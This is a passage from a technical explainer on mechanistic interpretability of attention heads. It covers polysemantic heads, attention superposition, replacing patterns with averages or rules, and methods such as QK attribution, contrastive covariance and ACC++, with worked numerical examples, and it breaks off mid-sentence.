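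The features involved differed completely between tasks. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice is never active together with the key feature for classifying sentiment. But the head's key matrix maps several such features close together, though they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, which is to help the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention. They are not fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples and lack a description precise enough to test on every text.

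An attention pattern from one prompt correctly shows which of the line-width head's functions is active on that prompt, but not what its other functions are. The answer-selection head may have the same function everywhere, while the features that produce its scores change from task to task.

### One function across several heads

A model can also spread one attentional function over several heads, each of which serves other functions too. This is called attention superposition. If it is common, no single head's pattern shows the whole function, so we would miss it by reading heads one at a time.

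A polysemantic head doesn't by itself imply superposition. An MLP neuron writes in a single direction, so later components need other neurons to tell its meanings apart, but a head can write in many directions. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could write its output for years in one direction and for line breaks in another, which would let a later component tell them apart from this head alone. They have not determined whether the line-width head works this way.

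Some evidence for superposition comes from small models. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies models trained to solve regression problems. In a model with two heads per task, a separate pair of heads handled each task. In a model with only three heads for two tasks, all three heads contributed to both. This shows that training can produce shared heads when there are too few for each task to have its own pair, at least in a very simple setting.

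In language models the evidence is less direct. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active in questions beginning with "Which". Three heads in one layer each accounted for more than 10% of the variance in its activation, and together they moved information from the word "Which". *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that about 25% of the learned units in a sparse replacement for attention layers corresponded to several original heads.

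Neither result establishes superposition in the full sense. Several heads may contribute to one feature because they do the same job, and a trained replacement may combine heads that researchers could also understand separately. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) notes that many heads often seem to do the same thing on a certain type of text, and takes this as some evidence for superposition. It also reports that the people who first proposed the idea later decided their toy example was not quite an instance of it.

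Luger and colleagues suspect that superposition exists but know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. A convincing example would be a function that is hard to recognise in any single head but clear when we look at a few heads together. The heads that jointly determine where to break a line don't qualify, because each can be understood on its own.

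## When can an attention pattern be replaced by an average or a simple rule?

A pattern recorded on one prompt gives the right weights for that prompt and implies nothing about any other. Researchers often want more than that. When we call something a "previous-token head", we claim that one short description gives its weights on every text. If the claim is true, we can use the description in place of the head's QK circuit. Such summaries come in several forms:

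| Summary | Weights it gives | Can the wording of the text change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | All weight on the token a set distance back | No |
| Dataset mean | The average weight for each pair of positions over many texts | No |
| Uniform average | Equal weight on all tokens, or on all tokens of one class | Only by changing the length or where the class occurs |
| Low-rank or clustered approximation | Weights computed from simplified queries and keys | Yes |
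| Written rule | For example, all weight on the token after the last match | Yes |

Replacing an attention pattern with a fixed offset or a dataset mean removes the pattern path, because changing the wording of the input can no longer alter where the head attends. A written rule keeps a simpler form of that path.

### What an average leaves out

A source contributes A_j v_j to a head's output, where v_j is again what the head would add if all its attention were on source j. Averaged over many texts, this contribution is

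E[A_j v_j] = E[A_j] E[v_j] + Cov(A_j, v_j).

If we replace the weights with their mean, we keep the first term but lose the covariance, which measures whether the head attends more to a position when that position holds particular content. The function of many heads depends on this selectivity.

Suppose our two sources have values of 2 and −2 in half of all texts, and −2 and 2 in the other half. The head always gives a weight of 0.75 to the source with value 2 and 0.25 to the other, so it always adds 1 to the logit. The mean weight on each source is 0.5, so with the mean pattern the head adds 0 in every text. Using the pattern recorded for each text would give the correct value of 1.

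Replacing attention weights with their mean does no harm if the weights barely vary between texts, or if the positions competing for attention have similar value vectors. We can't tell from an attention plot how often either condition holds in a real model, so we need experiments.

### Mean patterns in trained models

The best-known experiment uses older models that read text in both directions. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, took two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa and replaced every head's attention pattern with its mean over a set of unlabelled texts. They kept the models' weights fixed, trained a small classifier on top, and compared its scores with those of a classifier trained on the unmodified model. Scores fell by 8% on average across six tasks. When they replaced only half of the patterns, using a learned estimate to choose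 the heads that depended least on input-specific patterns, scores usually fell very little.

The mean patterns were mostly simple. In about 90% of them, tokens attended mainly to themselves or their neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Hassid and colleagues moved the final separator to the last position in every input, because averaging over inputs with the separator in different positions would have spread its weight across those positions.

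The average drop of 8% hides large differences between tasks. For the smaller RoBERTa model, we can compare the mean patterns with a version in which the heads add nothing at all:

| Task | Original patterns | Mean patterns | Heads add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Classifying sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
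| Judging whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

A classifier can do fairly well on most of these tasks without any attention, so a small drop from the original score isn't good evidence that the mean is a good summary. The share of attention's benefit that the mean preserves is more informative. It is about nine tenths for finding names (0.32 of 0.35) but only a quarter for judging implication (0.03 of 0.12). On CoLA the score falls by a third, although the paper reports that no drop exceeded 20%.

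The difference may arise because names can be recognised from nearby words, while judging implication requires comparing particular words across two sentences. In another test that supports this explanation, they gave every head the same pattern, with weights that decrease with distance. The score for finding names rose from 0.57 without attention to 0.77, but the score for implication stayed about the same (0.65 against 0.66).

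Models with higher original scores also dropped more after the replacement, so these results may understate the drop for stronger models. Scores fell more on predicting masked words, the models' original training task, than on the six other tasks. Hassid and colleagues think this is because the models are specialised for that task, not because it needs more attention. As evidence, they cite a smaller drop in ELECTRA, which was trained on a different objective. But this comparison is weak, because ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting masked words and its score had less room to fall.

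### Training with constant patterns

The models in the experiments above had learned to use attention before it was removed. A model trained without it from the start might learn to do the same tasks in other ways. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a Llama-style model from scratch. One version kept W_Q and W_K at their random starting values. Another, called MixiT, replaced each attention pattern with a random matrix that stayed the same for every input.

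Of the two versions, only MixiT has constant attention patterns. In the version with frozen W_Q and W_K, the attention scores still depend on the residual stream vectors, and training can change those vectors until even a random W_QK gives high scores to the right pairs.

| Task | Ordinary attention | Frozen W_Q and W_K | Constant random patterns (MixiT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value by its key | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
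| Repeated induction (k-hop) | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Predicting Wikipedia text (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |

In the retrieval task, the model sees up to 30 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to produce that key's value. The position of the answer depends on which key comes last, so a constant pattern cannot select it. MixiT did no better than guessing one of the listed values at random, which is right about 13% of the time. The version with frozen W_Q and W_K solved the task by forming an induction head.

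For sentiment, constant patterns did slightly better than learned ones. Dong and colleagues suggest that one can judge a review from its words taken together, without looking up any particular detail. They propose MixiT's score as a test of whether a task requires reasoning from the context. A high score does show that the task can be done with constant patterns, but a low score is harder to interpret, because the patterns were random and well-chosen constants might have done better.

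Even a task that seems to need no retrieval can benefit from learned attention. Dong and colleagues trained small models to memorise random associations between pairs of numbers and a third number. Models with ordinary attention reached 100%, those with frozen W_Q and W_K reached 69%, and MixiT reached 67%. Models with frozen MLP layers reached only 19%, so the MLPs probably do most of the memorising, with some help from attention.

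This doesn't show whether a model with ordinary attention would still work if its patterns were replaced. For example, all three versions could do modular addition perfectly, but they may have learned to do it in different ways.

### Modular addition

Modular addition works like a clock: three hours after 10 o'clock, it is 1 o'clock. For two numbers a and b and a modulus p, we can place each number on a circle at the angle wa or wb, where w is a multiple of 2π/p. A model can then embed a as the pair (cos wa, sin wa). To find the sum, it needs to add the angles, and trigonometry gives

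cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The first formula gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, which is the cosine of 30°, the angle of 1 o'clock.

Each term on the right multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A head can compute these products if its weights depend on the input, because its output is a weight times a value. With constant weights, it can only add the two quantities.

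To see how, suppose a head at the position of b attends to a with a weight A and to b with the remaining 1 − A. With two positions, A is a sigmoid function of the difference s between their scores, and for small s it is approximately ½ + s/4. Let the query turn b into a score difference of s = ε cos wb, where ε is small, and let the value at a be cos wa. The contribution from a is then approximately

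½ cos wa + (ε/4) cos wa cos wb.

The second term is one of the products we need. Another head with s = −ε sin wb and a value of sin wa supplies the other product, and together they give (ε/4) cos w(a+b). The remaining terms depend on a alone or on b alone, and other parts of the model could cancel them.

If we recorded A on one prompt and treated it as constant, we would still get the right output, but we would attribute the product to a, whose value the head moves, even though b matters just as much. If we replaced A with its average over all pairs, the product would disappear.

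In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what a model learns when products of this kind aren't available. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention that weights both positions equally. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that a transformer used the trigonometric formulas above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The model with constant attention used a different algorithm, which they named Pizza.

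The Pizza algorithm starts from the average of the two embeddings, which is the midpoint between two points on the circle:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoint is on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum. For 10 and 3 on the 12-hour clock, it is at 15°, half of the 30° we want. The MLP layer then has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a ReLU layer, which sets negative numbers to zero, can easily compute an absolute value. The resulting logit for a candidate answer c is approximately

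|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The Clock algorithm gives the same logit without the first factor. That factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is small when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, which makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable for those pairs. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the model can't tell these pairs apart although their sums differ. Models compensate by using several circles with different values of w. The constant-attention model got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

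Zhong and colleagues compared that model's logits with both formulas, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%. They also trained models with a mixture of ordinary and constant attention. At a fixed width, the models switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. But ordinary attention does not guarantee the Clock algorithm. After several tries, they trained a wider model with ordinary attention that met their criteria for Pizza.

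More recent work disputes that the two types of model differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-analysed the trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the Clock model, the inputs to the MLP neurons formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of their variance. If attention supplied the products, the inputs would have formed a circle, with one point for each sum. The result for the Pizza model was almost the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

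This is strong evidence about the inputs to the neurons. Zhong and colleagues measured how the logits and their gradients depend on a and b, and the two models did differ on those measures. Both sets of measurements can be right, but the newer ones make it doubtful that the Clock model depends on attention for multiplication. A direct test would be to replace the trained model's attention pattern with its mean over all pairs and check whether the model can still add. If it can, its attention acted only as an average, although nothing forced it to.

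### Testing a description of induction heads

Induction heads cannot have constant attention patterns, because they attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. But the usual account of them uses a simple fixed-offset rule for the first-layer head that supplies their keys, saying that it attends to the previous token.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test such accounts. A hypothesis about a model implies that some of its activations don't matter for a given behaviour. The test replaces those activations with activations from another text and checks whether the behaviour persists. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, including two induction heads in the second layer.

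The researchers selected places in ordinary text where induction is likely to help. The model's loss there was 0.160. When they ran the induction heads on unrelated text, it rose to 0.213. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this difference of 0.053 it recovered:

| Hypothesis about the inputs to the induction heads | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Keys come only from the previous-token head, and queries and values only from the token embeddings | 35% |
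| All first-layer heads contribute, but their patterns can come from unrelated text, and only the previous token matters for keys and only the current one for queries and values | 62% |
| The last three tokens matter for queries and keys | 76% |
| In addition, the previous-token head and three other heads need their real patterns | 91% |
| Only the last three tokens matter, but for queries the three other heads act as if they always attended to the current token | 86% |

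The textbook account recovered about a third of the loss. Its parts recovered more when tested separately: 79% for the keys, 90% for the values and 51% for the queries. The queries recovered the least because they also depend on what first-layer heads have added to the residual stream, which the textbook account leaves out.

The three other heads show why a mean pattern can be the wrong summary even when a simple rule describes the attention. Each head tends to attend to every copy of the current token. From " Democratic", for example, one head attends to all the earlier occurrences of " Democratic". Copies can be anywhere in a text, so the mean pattern puts some weight on the current token and spreads the rest thinly over everything else. A head using this mean pattern would mostly move information from unrelated tokens.

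In the first layer, however, all copies of a token have the same value vector, so how the head divides its attention among them doesn't affect the output. Assuming that the head attends only to the current token therefore gives nearly the right output, even though the attention pattern is wrong. Using this rule for the queries raised their separate score from 87% to 97%.

These percentages are ratios of losses, not the share of the mechanism that someone has understood. They can exceed 100% or be negative, and they come from one small model on selected tokens. A vaguer hypothesis also tends to score better because it lets more of the model run as normal, so the researchers preferred the last hypothesis in the table, at 86%, to the one that recovered 91% but was less specific about what the heads do.

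### Simplified models on new data

A summary may also work only on texts like the ones used to find it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets of 20 types. The training texts had at most 10 levels of nesting. The first layer used broad attention to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to attend to the last unmatched opening bracket.

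They simplified the second layer in three separate ways. The first projected its queries and keys onto a few main directions, the second replaced each query and key with the nearest of a small number of cluster centres, and the third gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. The pattern still depends on the text in all three, so they are less drastic simplifications than a constant pattern.

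With only four directions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures from training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The clustered version also got worse. Both kept coarse features of depth, such as whether it is odd or even, but lost finer ones that the original model needs for new structures.

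Giving all the attention to the highest-scoring position matched the original model well on new structures, but on texts with deeper nesting it was slightly *more* accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. Friedman and colleagues found that in some of the cases the original got wrong, it gave the correct bracket the most attention but also gave too much to others. The rule "attends to the last unmatched bracket" would then correctly identify the position with the most attention but fail to predict the error.

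They repeated the test with four-layer models trained on Java code, projecting the queries and keys of one head at a time onto 16 of 64 directions. One head, which seemed to be an induction head, stood out when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying it left 75% of the originally correct predictions unchanged in Java, and as few as 61% in programming languages the model had not seen. The gap between Java and the other languages was much smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby characters.

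Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified them using only data from the training distribution. More varied data might have helped. Still, matching a model on text like its training data evidently isn't enough to show that a summary will predict the model's behaviour on other inputs, particularly for heads that have to select one exact position.

### Counting brackets with an average

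Sometimes an average summarises an attention pattern well enough to predict where a model will fail. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, which makes it much easier to trace how one component affects another. One task they studied was to end a list with one closing bracket, or with two if the list is nested.

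The model solves this in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a "bracket detector".
2. A head in layer 2 averages the detector over the whole text so far. Its queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so all the scores are nearly equal and softmax gives each of n tokens a weight of about 1/n.
3. A head in layer 4 reads this average as a measure of depth, and promotes the double bracket if it is high enough.

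For the head in layer 2, the summary "attends equally to everything" is nearly exact, and we know why from its queries and keys. But the pattern is not quite constant, because the weights depend on the number of tokens, n. Suppose the detector has a value of 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold for nesting is 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.2 for a nested list with two, so the model closes both correctly.

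This predicts two kinds of error. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and the model should treat the list as flat. If an unmatched bracket occurs in a comment before a flat list of the original length, the average rises to 0.2, and the model should treat the list as nested. Gao and colleagues found both errors. The first error also occurred in the full sparse model, before they removed the parts the task doesn't need, and it closely followed the strength of the depth signal.

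Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. This suggests that they also average over the text, although a model could fail on long lists for other reasons. The three steps somewhat simplify even the sparse model's circuit. They leave out 11 of its attention channels and 48 of its MLP neurons, and Gao and colleagues say they are only "reasonably confident" in their account.

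An average would not work for the head in layer 4, which compares the depth signal with an attention sink whose score sets the threshold. In a flat list, the sink has by far the highest score and takes nearly all the attention. In a nested list, the other tokens outscore the sink, and the head moves information that promotes the double bracket. If half of the lists were nested, the mean pattern would give the sink about half of the attention every time. The head would then promote the double bracket equally for flat and nested lists, and the model would lose the distinction that the head in layer 2 computed.

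## How can an attention score be traced to its causes?

When no average or simple rule can replace a head's pattern, we have to work out where its scores come from. Scores are easier to break down than patterns because the formula s_ij = x_i^T W_QK x_j contains no softmax and is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. Kamath and colleagues use this property to split a score into contributions from pairs of features, a method they call QK attribution.

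### Multiplying out the score

Kamath and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. With its features, we can write the vector at the query position as

x_i = Σ_m a_m d_m + b + e_i.

Here a_m is the activation of feature m, d_m is its direction, b is a constant bias, and e_i is the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The vector at the key position has its own activations a'_n and its own error:

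x_j = Σ_n a'_n d_n + b + e_j.

Substituting both into the formula for the score gives

s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n a_m a'_n (d_m^T W_QK d_n) + terms that contain b or an error.

The double sum has one term for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. The other terms pair the bias and the errors with the features and with each other. All the terms add up exactly to the score, but if the terms that include errors are large, the feature pairs explain only part of the score.

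*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the same expansion for a reconstruction without errors. Each feature pair has a coefficient, d_m^T W_QK d_n, which depends only on the weights and is therefore the same on every prompt. The features' activations scale this coefficient to give the pair's contribution to the score on a particular prompt.

One prompt that Kamath and colleagues studied mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". Let source 1 in our two-source example be "Sue", and let the query position be the second "Mary". With invented numbers, and with the bias and errors set to zero, its score of ln 3 (about 1.1) could split like this:

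| | Key feature "token after *Mary*", activation 1 | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query feature "*Mary*", activation 2 | 2 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.6 |
| Query feature "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 1 | 1 × 1 × (−0.1) = −0.1 | 1 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A row total is how much the score would fall if we removed that query feature, and a column total is how much it would fall if we removed that key feature. Each term depends on both a query feature and a key feature, so it is counted in both a row total and a column total. The row totals add up to the whole score, as do the column totals, so adding effects from the two sides would count terms twice.

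The table has two large entries in different rows and columns, so its rank is 2. In a table of rank 1, every row is a multiple of the others. For example, the rows could be (0.6, 0.2) and (0.225, 0.075), which also add up to 1.1. The first key feature would then contribute three times as much as the second, whichever query feature is active. With rank 2, the query determines which key feature contributes more. "*Mary*" mainly raises the score of the token that followed "Mary", and the aunt feature mainly raises the score of names of aunts. One head can therefore make two independent comparisons and add the results.

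Kamath and colleagues found this structure in the real prompt: the two matching pairs contributed strongly, and the cross terms did not contribute. They concluded that the rank was at least 2, but called even this picture a dramatic oversimplification. Another contribution came from the query-side bias and general features for names on the key side, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query.

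### Normalisation and position

Kamath and colleagues handle normalisation by passing each feature's direction through a linearised version of it and folding any constant offset into b. As in attribution graphs, this treats the denominator as fixed. The terms still add up to the score on the recorded prompt, but they leave out each feature's effect on the denominator. Suppose a vector is the sum of two perpendicular features of lengths 3 and 4, so its length is 5. Removing the first feature reduces the length to 4. If the normalisation divides by length, everything the second feature contributes then grows by a quarter, and the attribution leaves out this increase.

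Rotary position embeddings, which many recent models use, require a larger change to the formula. As *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the model groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. The dot product then depends on position only through the distance i − j. In place of a single W_QK, the head has a different matrix for each distance,

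W_Q^T R_(i−j) W_K,

where R_(i−j) is the rotation for that distance. A feature pair therefore no longer has one coefficient. For a query pair and a key pair that are both (1, 0), the product is cos(θ(i − j)), where θ is the angle per position. If θ is 1 radian, the product is 1 at distance 0 and −0.99 at distance 3. If θ is 0.01, it is still above 0.999 at distance 3. Fast rotations are thus suited to attending by distance and slow ones to matching content. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) reports that trained heads follow this division. Some models also leave part of each query and key unrotated, and that part contributes the same amount at every distance.

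Kamath and colleagues describe their method for ordinary attention layers and expect it to extend to rotary embeddings. Their case studies do not analyze position, although it probably matters. For example, if a text contains several names preceded by titles, each name has to attend to its own title.

### Why one position beat another

A list of the largest terms in a score can still give the wrong reason for the attention weight. The weights in a row compete, and dividing one by another cancels the softmax's denominator:

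ln(A_ij / A_im) = s_ij − s_im.

So the score for source j alone doesn't explain its weight. We have to explain why the head attends more to j than to source m, which we do by subtracting m's table of terms from j's.

Suppose source 2 is another aunt's name, "Sally", with the aunt feature also at 0.5. This feature and the aunt feature at the query together contribute 0.6, as they do for "Sue". Suppose "Sally" also has a feature for first names, which contributes −0.6 when paired with the query feature "*Mary*". The score for source 2 is then still 0.

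| Pair of features | Source 1 | Source 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*Mary*" and "token after *Mary*" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Aunt feature and "token after *Mary*" | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Aunt feature and aunt feature | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "*Mary*" and "first name" | 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The match between the aunt features is one of the two largest terms for "Sue", but it doesn't help "Sue" outscore "Sally". Over half of the advantage comes from a negative term at "Sally", which the table for "Sue" doesn't contain. Removing the aunt feature from the query would lower the score for "Sue" by 0.5 and the score for "Sally" by 0.6, so the weight on "Sue" would rise slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77. The match would account for a good part of the advantage "Sue" has over a word that isn't a name.

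Score differences also avoid saturation. If source 1 has a weight of 0.999, the score difference is ln 999, or about 6.9, and it still splits exactly into its terms. But the size of a term doesn't measure how much the weight would change if that term were removed. Removing a term of 1 would lower the weight only to about 0.997, while removing all 6.9 would lower it to 0.5.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores, not the attention pattern. They calculate the terms for every position, including the negative ones, but have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects. A researcher has to look for them by hand, which in a text of 1,000 tokens could mean comparing one position's table of terms with hundreds of others. Checking only the few competitors with the highest scores is more practical, but it would miss a position that would have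 scored highest without a strong negative term.

### Which heads carried an edge

A QK attribution explains one head's attention score at one pair of positions, and a large model has far too many combinations of heads and position pairs to inspect them all. To find the ones that matter for an output, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings, which measure how much of each edge in an attribution graph passes through each head.

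Take a source feature with activation a_s and direction v_s, and a target feature one layer later with activation a_t and direction v_t. The edge between them is the sum of a part through the attention heads, a part through the MLP layer and a part that the residual stream carries unchanged. The loading of head h is its term in the attention part:

a_s a_t (v_t^T W_OV^h v_s) A^h_ts,

where A^h_ts is the weight from the target's position to the source's position. Suppose the activations are 3 and 2. If one head has a bracket of 0.4 and a weight of 0.75, its loading is 1.8. If a second head has a bracket of 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, its loading is 0.3. The first head then carries about 86% of the attention part, so we would start with its QK attribution. The loading itself treats the attention weight as given, like any fixed-pattern calculation.

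The formula requires the two features to be in adjacent layers. In a graph built from transcoders, an edge can span many layers. Each layer in between multiplies the number of possible paths, just as it does for virtual heads, so the number grows exponentially with the gap. Kamath and colleagues note that cross-layer transcoders don't solve this problem, though a search algorithm might find the important paths. They experimented with three ways to prevent long paths altogether:

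- They replaced the attention layers with a kind of transcoder whose features move between positions.
- They added features from autoencoders trained on the output of every attention layer.
- They used autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, and drew edges only between adjacent layers.

In all three options, every path has to stop at a feature after at most one head, which Kamath and colleagues call checkpointing. Several heads can still contribute to the same edge in parallel, but not in sequence. Kamath and colleagues chose the third option because the first two let errors accumulate in the residual stream until error nodes dominated the attributions.

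The drawback is that the edges, unlike those in a transcoder graph, are not linear. Each edge now passes through the MLP layer itself and depends on that layer's gradient. Suppose an MLP neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, and two features contribute −0.6 and 0.5 to its input. The output and the gradient are both zero, so neither feature gets credit through this neuron, but removing the first would raise the output to 0.5. Kamath and colleagues warn that such attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only very close to the prompt. In effect, they accept in the MLP layers the kind of problem that saturation causes in attention.

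The evidence for the method comes from case studies in which altering the features it identified changed both the attention and the output. These tests support the explanations of those prompts, but they don't measure how often the largest terms would predict a change in attention on an arbitrary prompt.

### Other starting points

QK attribution needs an autoencoder for every layer, and any errors in those autoencoders carry over to the result. Three methods from 2026 start from something else or organise the calculation differently:

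| Method | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| QK attribution | Autoencoder features at both positions | The feature pairs that add up to one score |
| Contrastive covariance | Many queries, with keys that do and don't match on a chosen property | The directions in which a head compares that property |
| ACC++ | One run of the model, and the weights | A graph of the earlier components that cause attention on one prompt |
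| Crosscoder coefficients | One dictionary shared by all layers, and the weights | A number for every feature pair, which applies to any prompt |

### Contrastive covariance

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a guess about what a head compares, such as the category of an item. They test the guess in four steps:

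1. Collect many queries. For each one, take a key that matches it on the property and a key that doesn't, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
2. For each query and key, form the matrix q k^T, which contains every product of a query entry and a key entry. Average it over the matching pairs, and separately over the others.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. Anything that is the same in both cancels.
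4. Apply a singular value decomposition to the difference. This writes a matrix as a sum of paired directions, here one for queries and one for keys, each with a strength called its singular value.

The number of pairs needed to capture 99% of the squared size of the matrix is an estimate of the property's rank.

Suppose queries and keys have two entries, and the first encodes the property as 1 or −1. The product of the first entries is 1 for matching pairs and −1 for the others, so its average differs by 2 between the two groups. If the second entry is unrelated to the property, all the other products have the same average in both groups. The difference matrix then has a 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It has rank 1, and its query and key directions both point along the first entry.

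Lee and colleagues first trained single attention heads on an artificial task with a known answer. Each head had to find the one item out of 16 that matched a query on two hidden properties. The method recovered the true rank of both properties when their ranks added up to less than the number of entries in a key. When the key had fewer entries, the head represented the properties in shared dimensions, and the recovered ranks were no longer reliable. Lee and colleagues tested the recovered directions by swapping the parts of the target item's key and another item's key that lay in those directions. Swapping the parts for both properties moved all the attention to the other item.

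They then studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. In Llama, one direction was enough for each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles. Swapping the components of two keys along these five directions moved attention from one category to another much more effectively than swapping along five random directions, but did not move all of it. In a second task, the prompt assigns nine objects to boxes and asks which box contains one of them. Heads can find the answer by the object's place in the list, which took two or three dimensions, or by its identity, which usually took nine or ten. Changing both the place and identity components moved most of the attention.

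The recovered directions can also be used to split an attention score into parts. Lee and colleagues project the query onto the directions for list order, then project what is left onto those for identity, and treat the remainder as unexplained. The dot product of each part with the key gives that part's contribution to the score. If the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part counts towards order because it is projected first. In one example, identity contributed more than order, possibly because it has more dimensions. Part of the scores remained unexplained.

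A measured remainder shows that the hypothesis is incomplete, but not what is missing. The method finds only properties that someone thought to test. The result also depends on how well the pairs are matched. If fruits in the prompts tended to come early in the list, the difference would reflect position as well as category.

### ACC++

The directions from contrastive covariance show what a head compares, but not which parts of the model wrote that information into the residual stream. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ACC++ to identify those parts (ACC stands for attention-causal communication).

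One method applies a singular value decomposition to W_QK, which gives a head's paired directions for queries and keys. It also writes the residual stream as the sum of the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers, plus the embedding. Each combination of one component and one direction is a candidate signal. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 Small has 118 such components before it and 64 directions, so there are 7,552 candidates on the query side alone.

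To rank the candidates for source j, they use integrated gradients on the softmax. Let g_m be the amount that a signal adds to the score of source m, and let A_m(t) be the weight on source m after multiplying every score in the row by t. The signal's credit is

∫₀¹ A_j(t) (g_j − Σ_m g_m A_m(t)) dt.

The bracket compares how much the signal adds to source j's score with how much it adds on average across all sources. A signal that raises every score equally gets no credit, and one that lowers only the competing sources' scores gets positive credit. The ranking therefore includes inhibitory effects automatically, which QK attribution cannot yet do.

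With only two sources, each signal's credit is proportional to its contribution to the score difference. For the two query features in our example, the formula gives "*Mary*" about 0.27 and the aunt feature about −0.02. These add up to 0.25, the difference between the weight on "Sue" (0.75) and what it would be if the scores were equal (0.5).

ACC++ uses integrated gradients only to decide which signal to remove first, and calculates them across just one softmax. This limits its reliance on a method that predicted the effect of removing tokens from BERT very poorly. ACC++ removes the signal with the highest credit, recomputes the attention weight, and continues until the weight falls below a threshold, taking the removed signals as the explanation. It searches the query side and the key side separately, and on the key side it removes a signal from every source position at once. It then repeats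 the procedure for the earlier heads it has found.

The threshold is k/n, where n is the number of positions the head can attend to and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With 20 positions and k = 2.5, a weight counts as explained once it falls below 0.125. Franco and colleagues chose this range as a heuristic because it separates nearly even attention from unusually concentrated attention in their data. Lower values of k produce larger graphs.

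They compared ACC++ with an earlier version, ACC, which used a linear stand-in for the softmax and chose components and directions separately. On the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name, the new graphs were much smaller:

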